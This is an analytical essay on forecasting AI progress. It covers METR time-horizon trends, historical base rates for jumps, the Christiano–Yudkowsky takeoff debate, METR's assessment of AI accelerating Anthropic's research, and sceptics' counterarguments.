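The longest time horizons are also the hardest to measure. In early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's task suite had very few long tasks and that Opus 4.6 could already solve most of them at least some of the time. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take. By May METR was warning that its measurements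 above 16 hours were unreliable.

The new tasks raise that ceiling, but measuring longer horizons takes more skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours. If horizons keep doubling every few months, METR will need tasks twice as long each time.

### Extending the line from 27 hours

A work-year of 40 hours a week for 50 weeks is 2,000 hours. Going from 27 to 2,000 hours is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. That would take about 22 months if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and about 43 months if it doubles every seven. AI would then complete year-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by October 2028 at the faster pace and by July 2030 at the slower one.

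METR's January 2026 figures show how the forecast depends on the starting year. All the dates below are calculated from 27 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | March 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | February 2029 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | May 2028 |

The same data give dates nearly two years apart, depending on how many years the trend is fitted to. A longer window averages out noise but includes years when developers used different methods. A shorter one reflects current methods but includes so few models that a single outlier can change the trend. The right choice depends on whether whatever sped up progress after 2023 will continue, which can't be determined from the fit.

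All of these dates fall before late 2031, though, so the window hardly matters to someone who accepts the trend and cares only whether year-long software tasks become possible within five years. It matters a lot for how far AI goes beyond that. By late 2031, a seven-month doubling time would give a horizon of about 10,000 hours, or five work-years, while a 3.6-month doubling time would give 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 work-years. By late 2036, the faster trend would reach about 146 million work-years, which doesn't correspond to any real task.

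Well before that point, task length may stop being a meaningful unit. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project splits fairly easily and a project of many years nearly always should be split. Very few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a bug is an hour long. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces. That threshold is only 1.6 doublings above 27 hours, but the 27-hour horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, and reliable work needs a far higher rate.

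Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from a shared understanding that written instructions don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without it might take two months. Still, her argument weakens any forecast that treats 2,000 hours as a threshold. The important change could come much earlier, or dividing work well could turn out to be a judgement task that the software trend does little to predict.

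### Whether the trend will last

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that the trend will last. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR rejects an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and adds that tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The method can therefore detect a slowdown only after it has begun.

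The trend could also bend upwards. Epoch AI's curve-fitting test couldn't separate a steady fast trend from continuing acceleration.

A forecast therefore depends on what caused the faster growth. If it came mainly from expanding reinforcement learning when that used very little computing power, growth should slow once such training takes up a large share of the computing budget and developers can no longer easily multiply it. The time horizon had shown no such slowdown by November 2026. This is evidence against an imminent return to the seven-month rate, but two years of fast growth don't show that it can continue for ten.

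A reasonable forecaster might give the 3.6-month doubling time a good chance of lasting another year and a much lower chance of lasting until 2031. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months tomorrow, AI would reach month-long software tasks (167 hours) in about 18 months.

### How often past technologies jumped

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that nothing unusual will happen. Forecasters estimate how often unusual things do happen from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past.

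AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for level jumps, and Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group examined 37 trends, including the height of the tallest structure, the longest bridge span and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. For each trend, it collected historical data, extended the earlier trend as a line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented.

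"Discontinuous progress investigation", by AI Impacts, found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. They include the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new class of superconductor in 1987. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

Very large jumps occurred in ten of the 37 trends. AI Impacts chose trends in which it thought a jump was likely, so the share in ordinary trends should be lower than 27%. The count also doesn't give a chance per decade, because the trends cover periods from decades to thousands of years and some contain more than one jump.

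The choice of metric also matters a lot, because someone searching for jumps can usually find a metric that has one. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Some other records came from very large projects, such as the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that was far larger than any ship before it and lost its owners a lot of money.

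Measuring jumps in years is also a problem for AI because AI now advances so much in a year. At the ECI's recent rate, a ten-year jump in level would be 140 points, while the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra was 36. A two-year jump would be remarkable in AI but minor in the history of bridges. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump of a century, but poor evidence about jumps of one to three years, which matter most to a forecast for 2036.

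### Laplace's rule and the choice of reference class

For an event that has never happened, forecasters sometimes use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Suppose that the event has the same unknown probability p every year, and that before any evidence every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After T years without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next n years is

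n / (T + n + 1)

For a given p, the chance of T failures in a row is (1 − p)^T, and averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(T + 1). The same average for T + n failures is 1/(T + n + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives (T + 1)/(T + n + 1), which is the chance of n more failures after T have occurred, and subtracting that from 1 gives the rule.

Suppose the event is AI running a research project from start to finish without help. AI became a named research field in 1956, so counting from then gives 70 years of failure by 2026 and a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of success in the next ten years. But one could also argue that serious attempts began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers turned to the methods behind today's models. Counting from 2012 gives 14 years of failure and a 10/25 chance, or 40%. For the next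 five years, the chance is about 7% counting from 1956 and 25% counting from 2012.

Both calculations use the same arithmetic. Their results differ because of the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and Laplace's rule doesn't specify which one to use. If the event is instead a level jump of about six months, one probably happened in 2024. Counting it as one success in 14 years gives a 65% chance of at least one more by 2036. Counting research effort instead of years also raises the result. If the total effort ever spent on AI quadruples over the next ten years, that decade will contain three times as many attempts as the past, and the rule gives about 75%.

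The rule's starting assumption is also questionable. With T set to 0 and n to 1, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying, which is implausibly high for a problem this hard. Davidson raised this objection in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) and used a much lower starting chance, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. Measuring research effort in years, researchers and computing power, he reached a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

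These calculations deliberately leave out how close AI already is. The growth in AI's time horizon from two seconds to 27 hours in under eight years is strong evidence that the odds in 2027 are not the same as they were in 1957. Laplace's rule is best used as a starting estimate and then adjusted, and anyone who quotes a base rate for AI should give it for at least two reference classes. If the results are as far apart as 12% and 40%, the base rate gives little guidance.

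### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered a reason why jumps should be rare, which a base rate does not provide. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That version would already be very valuable, so people would be using it, and the better one would arrive in a world that AI had already changed.

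The argument relies on competition. If many well-funded groups want something and a crude version is worth money, somebody will build the crude version as soon as it is possible, so large jumps should occur mainly where few people were trying. The "slow" takeoff Christiano predicted would still be fast by historical standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one, and the world economy has never doubled in anything close to four years.

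The best-known counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in structure, yet only humans build cities and rockets. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so much easy improvement remained when that ability began to matter. AI developers constantly select for useful abilities, so less easy improvement should remain.

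Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in a 2021 written discussion with Christiano, published as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. He accepted that some curves are smooth, such as a language model's error at predicting text, but objected that nobody knew how to use them to predict the abilities people care about. GPT-3's prediction error was roughly on trend, but hardly anyone had used that trend to foresee what GPT-3 could do. In his view, gradualists point to a smooth curve after each surprise and wrongly conclude that the next important ability will also arrive smoothly.

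Yudkowsky also doubted that competition works as well as Christiano assumed. He argued that companies overlook good ideas for years, and that regulation and habit keep new technology out of much of the economy. So a slightly worse AI might exist without changing much, and a far more capable one could follow before world output had grown noticeably.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a question about the near future on which they disagreed. They eventually found one: whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result is evidence for Yudkowsky's view because he thought it at least twice as likely as Christiano did, but a single result at two-to-one odds should raise a neutral observer's confidence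 in that view only from 50% to about 67%.

Claude Mythos Preview fits parts of both arguments. A slightly worse model came first, and Mythos Preview was only modestly ahead of the trend in computer security. Yet the earlier model had almost never turned Firefox flaws into working attacks, and Mythos Preview did so reliably. Christiano's argument implies that a level jump of several years is unlikely while several rich companies compete to build the best model. The argument is much weaker against a threshold crossing, because a competitor's slightly worse model can still be below the threshold.

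## The argument that AI will speed up AI research

The optimists' main argument for expecting progress to accelerate, rather than continue at a steady rate, is that AI is getting better at AI research. They argue that it will therefore help produce better AI, which will be better still at AI research. If each round of this loop takes less time than the one before, progress will keep accelerating, which many writers call an intelligence explosion.

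The argument has four premises:

- AI can do a large share of AI research.
- More research labour leads to faster progress, even when experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, is limited.
- Improvements don't become harder to find so quickly that this cancels out the extra labour.
- The gains spread from AI research to other kinds of work.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 41% chance. The argument could also be partly right. If improvements get harder to find too quickly, progress under automated research could still be much faster than it is now without continuing to accelerate. If the gains don't spread beyond AI research, AI might outperform every human AI researcher but remain unreliable at most other jobs.

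### How much AI research AI already does

AI already does much of the programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

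Producing eight times as much code does not speed up research eightfold, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to zero, the researcher gets only twice as much done. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over or greatly speeds up at least nine-tenths of the work, which would have to include interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

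Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that code written today is as good and as concise as code written before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Experiments have found much smaller effects, though with older models. In early 2025 METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) repeated the study with AI from late 2025. Developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. METR thinks the benefit could be much larger among the developers and tasks that its experiment missed.

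People who estimate their own speed-up give higher figures. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Surveys like this are weak evidence. When Anthropic used one in February to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's review also argued that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before it can do the whole job, which supports the optimists' case.

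### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then investigated Anthropic directly. Its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, covers whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

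The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in his view, rules out that explanation. If he is right, Anthropic's recent progress reflects a faster pace and not just a one-time jump.

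The choice of method matters even more. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to a forecast about the best AI that anyone has built. If sustained for five years, 1.4 would add two years' worth of progress to the old trend, while 1.9 would add four and a half.

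METR was less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about the speed. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and believed that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. As far as METR knew, AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

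Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, and the details of its forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

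Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The agreement between the estimates is only mildly reassuring, since both organizations used much the same data.

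### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

She starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms supplied a share s of the earlier progress, then doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

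(1 + s) / s

The result is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Figures in a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), imply a similar factor, between 2.8 and 3.3. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to sixfold a year.

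Improving an algorithm takes experiment compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments continues on its previous trend, algorithmic progress needs four to nine times as much labour to go two to three times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Each new one then takes more work, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the boost may need to be about tenfold after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. She means that each researcher does ten days of work each day. That would help far more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people in a large team duplicate and wait for one another's work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

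Small changes in the inputs to this calculation produce large changes in the result. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, and we ignore the effect of using up easy improvements, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires 2.6 times as much labour and a speed-up of 3 requires 25 times as much. METR would not have been surprised by either speed-up. Under the same assumptions, if AI was responsible for a speed-up of 1.7, that would require about six times as much labour.

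Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers estimates this high implausible. He had earlier published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but then looked more closely at the figure of 12. It came from informal Slack polls in which staff clicked an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli suspects that the format encouraged high answers. He argues that people might say they were 12 times as productive but would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive.

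Tadepalli's main test uses serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold acceleration means AI is as useful to a company as having all its technical employees work without AI but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that under a sevenfold acceleration, Anthropic would rather lose either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute than lose its frontier models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

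When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, according to Tadepalli. Under the assumptions he used for Anthropic, both answers imply a serial labour acceleration of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the real effect at Anthropic was larger, but not by very much.

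The figure of 1.3 leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it understates the total benefit of AI. The comparison is still nearly right for this dispute, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, soon after Anthropic's progress began to speed up. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's answers are also opinions, about a hypothetical trade, and they come from a different company. They are a good reason to distrust the figure of 12, but they can't show that Anthropic's true number is close to 1.3.

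Davidson, whose model of the feedback loop treats each link separately, takes METR's result at face value and reaches a different conclusion from Tadepalli. Anthropic's research labour, adjusted for quality, seems to have grown very quickly while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. Davidson had expected a rise of that size to produce much less extra labour, so he became much more confident in the link from better AI to more research labour. If Tadepalli is right about the labour figures, most of that increase in confidence is unwarranted.

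### Whether experiment compute holds research back

Researchers find out whether an idea works by running experiments, often on thousands of chips. AI can propose many more ideas and write the code to test them, but the number of chips available stays the same. The effect on progress depends on how well the extra labour can make up for limited compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

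In a model by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli also uses, labour and experiment compute combine as follows:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

In this model, with experiment compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 12.6 times as fast. Extra labour helps less and less, but there is no limit to how fast progress can get. On a stricter view, fixed compute does set a limit, because at some point every experiment is already well chosen and researchers have to wait for results.

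METR's findings count against the most extreme form of that view, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. Davidson accepts this but finds more moderate versions plausible, in which compute stops the speed-up only at several times today's pace. A doubling is too small to test these moderate versions. He also raises the possibility that many new algorithms work only in larger training runs. In that case, progress would slow if training compute stopped growing, however many researchers there were. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Davidson gives this only a little weight, because METR was not confident about it and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

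Tadepalli argues that experiment compute may also explain much of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which goes into the final model, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Cotra's calculation, like Tadepalli's earlier one, assumed that experiment compute had stayed on its old trend.

Anthropic had a strong reason to depart from that trend. If AI makes researchers more productive, each can use more chips well, so a sensible company would give them more. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

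Such an increase would greatly reduce the labour needed to explain METR's result. For software progress to run 2.5 times as fast as before, Greenblatt's equation requires 5.3 times as much labour if experiment compute stays on trend, but only 3 times as much with twice the experiment compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that if Anthropic had scaled up its experiment compute in proportion to the boost from AI, AI's share of the acceleration would fall from METR's 80% to below 50%.

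Tadepalli infers this increase from Anthropic's incentives and gives no measurement of it. Chips are scarce, and those that Anthropic uses for experiments can't also serve customers or train the next model, so it may not have been able to add as much experiment compute as it wanted. AI may also have caused any such increase indirectly, by making the experiments more worthwhile. A forecast should still separate the effect of added compute from that of better models, because a better model can be used for research the day it is ready, while a company that needs more experiment compute has to buy chips and find electricity for them, or take them from other uses. The more the recent acceleration depended on compute, the less reason there is to expect it to be self-reinforcing.

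Tadepalli also argues that if AI's help with research were now decisive, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling away from the others. In the spring of 2026, Google DeepMind's leading public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far behind Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By November, Google had Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, and its public models were roughly comparable to its competitors'. Tadepalli has seen no good explanation of how Google could have caught up if its internal AI was weaker.

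This is evidence against a runaway lead, but only weak evidence about whether AI speeds up research. A company can catch up by using more compute, hiring, or reproducing methods its competitors have shown to work. Google may also have sped up its own research with AI, even if less than Anthropic did. As Tadepalli acknowledges, the gap between the companies' unreleased models may remain.

### Whether improvements become too hard to find

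Suppose that AI does add a great deal of research labour and that compute doesn't get in the way. Progress might still not keep accelerating, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form to describe the contest between growing effort and growing difficulty:

g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, g is its growth rate and L is the amount of research labour. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

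When people do all the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice as much research labour, for instance because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if the ratio is below 1. The table shows what this means if the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

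| λ | β | λ/β | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 42 months | 20 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. If they began now, they would finish in 2032 in the top row and in 2047 in the bottom row, even though the two rows have similar exponents and the first year looks much the same in both.

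The top row implies infinitely good software after 7.7 years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and note that in real systems, frictions usually slow growth long before it reaches infinity, turning the curve into an S-shape. They add that nobody knows when those frictions would begin to slow automated AI research. An S-curve could still include a jump of many years' progress before it levels off, so the fact that growth must eventually stop is a poor argument against a jump by 2036.

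The equation leaves out experiment compute, and including it can change the result. In Greenblatt's model, an increase in labour alone has 55% of the effect, on a logarithmic scale, that it would have if compute grew along with it. Multiplying the top row's λ by 0.55 gives 0.33, which lowers λ/β from 1.5 to about 0.83 and turns acceleration into a gradual slowdown. Better algorithms would offset some of this by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips, but they would help less with experiments that have to be as large as a real training run. Forecasters who agree about how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore still disagree about an intelligence explosion because of their views on compute.

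Also, L is proportional to A only when AI does nearly all of the work. While people still have to make some of the important decisions, they limit how much research gets done, and better software adds less than a proportional amount of labour. This is why much of the debate is about *full* automation of AI research, even though partial automation already speeds it up.

The recent acceleration provides a little evidence about λ and β. Some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress becoming easier for a while, not from extra research effort. Davidson thinks this suggests that research effort produces somewhat larger gains than he used to think.

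Davidson's reasoning also poses a problem for people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If extra labour from AI wasn't the cause, ordinary research effort must have produced more progress than expected, so the feedback loop would be stronger once AI did supply the effort. Davidson allows one exception: hiring or experiment compute may also have grown much faster than before. Tadepalli believes experiment compute did, so measuring how much of it Anthropic used in 2025 and 2026 would be valuable to both sides.

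A single year's average cannot show which row of the table applies, because a constant speed-up of 1.9 and one that rises from month to month can produce the same annual total. The monthly pattern would distinguish the two, but Anthropic releases too few models to show it clearly.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. That speed-up had a less than 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

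The group mainly forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Less than three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had put a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. Now all of the forecasters expected it to happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development down. They used several methods:

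| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the research speed-up that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
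| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress can accelerate without extra compute | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures model, keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods share much of the same evidence, so the agreement between their dates is less persuasive than it seems. Most of them depend on METR's estimate, on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity or on Anthropic's data about automation, so an error in one of these sources would move several dates at once. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, separately projects that AI will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection also extrapolates from Anthropic's data, so it adds little independent support.

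The earliest date comes from the least reliable method. Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times with different assumptions and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's result. Hardly any matched, and those that did were unusual in that AI already tended to have good research taste. This method is sound if the model was basically right and its typical assumptions were too cautious. If the model was wrong about how research works, or if METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, the method kept the wrong simulations. When the forecasters also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later. They investigated why their model had failed to predict the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

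The constant-rate extrapolation of research taste deserves more attention because it gives a date in 2027 without relying on a feedback loop. It assumes only that AI will keep improving at its recent pace. A sceptic has to argue either that this pace won't last or that research taste doesn't improve in step with measured capability. Research taste is hard to measure because choosing what to study requires judgement.

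Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project. He agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, and he now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely than he did before. But he describes the evidence for accelerating progress as far from overwhelming and thinks the question is still open.

### From AI research to other kinds of work

Lifland and colleagues also estimate a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a much stronger claim than predicting a superhuman AI researcher, and METR's assessment supports it much less.

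In the AI Futures model, going from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance at nearly everything is one more stage of AI research, so anything that speeds up the research makes both arrive sooner. Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines reject this assumption. They expect AI to run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the difficulty of collecting data on work that isn't AI research. METR's findings shouldn't change the mind of someone who already believed that progress would stall there.

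The limits of METR's measurements support this objection. The acceleration appears in benchmark scores for checkable tasks, and METR lists as one reason its conclusion could be too strong that the acceleration may be limited to such tasks.

AI research also suits a feedback loop unusually well, because many experiments finish within hours or days, all the materials are digital, and a training run produces a score at the end. Testing a new way of teaching children to read, by contrast, means waiting for the children to grow older. More researchers could design better reading studies, but they couldn't shorten that wait.

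Optimists can reply that a superhuman AI researcher would already have overcome part of this difficulty. Under the AI Futures definition, it must fully replace the best human researchers, including their judgement about which problems are worth years of effort. An AI that learned this judgement from sparse and delayed results would probably have learned something useful about working with poor feedback in general. It could also look for training methods that need less data, which would help in any field where data is expensive.

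No one knows how much would carry over, because no such system exists yet. A forecaster can handle this by splitting the question in two. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by late 2031 and, if it does, a 50% chance that AI will outperform experts at nearly everything by late 2036. Their probability that both will happen is 30%, and new evidence about the speed of AI research should mostly change the 60% estimate.

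## Arguments that generative AI will fall short of a jump

Besides doubting the research feedback loop, sceptics argue that today's models lack something essential, that training works well only on tasks with checkable results, that models rarely have new ideas, that resources will run short, and that new abilities take decades to change the economy. Someone who accepts the last argument can still expect a jump in capability of any size, but not large economic effects soon after it. The other arguments are against a jump in capability itself, though not all against the same kind of jump.

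| Argument | Jump it counts against | Jump it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Models lack something essential | Any large jump from present methods | A sudden gain once someone supplies the missing part |
| Training works best on checkable tasks | A jump in work that needs judgement | Further rapid gains in software and mathematics |
| Models seldom originate ideas | AI running research alone | Large gains in carrying out other people's ideas |
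| Chips, power or money will run short | A faster rate of progress after about 2030 | A jump before then |
| Capability takes decades to have effects | None | Any |

### The missing ingredient

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however much text they learn from. He thinks they lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of an action. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models.

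LeCun supports this by comparing how much data children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by eye. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) has processed about the same number of bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read all that text, yet LeCun thinks it contains much less information about how the physical world behaves than what the child has seen. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what arrived a moment earlier, and children born blind also learn to reason.

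He has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. If a model has a chance e of making a fatal error at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)^n

One argument that generative AI will fall short is that errors accumulate in long answers. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and a model can't recover from an error, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model can't recover was wrong. Agents now write far more than 10,000 tokens on a single task and often succeed, because they run tests, notice mistakes and go back to fix them.

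In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks cope badly with unfamiliar cases and that developers would have to combine them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In 2025 he wrote that recent models had improved because developers had done this, for instance by letting a model write and run programs. If he is right, language models alone did hit a limit, and developers have found a way around it. That limit then matters little for forecasts of what whole systems can do.

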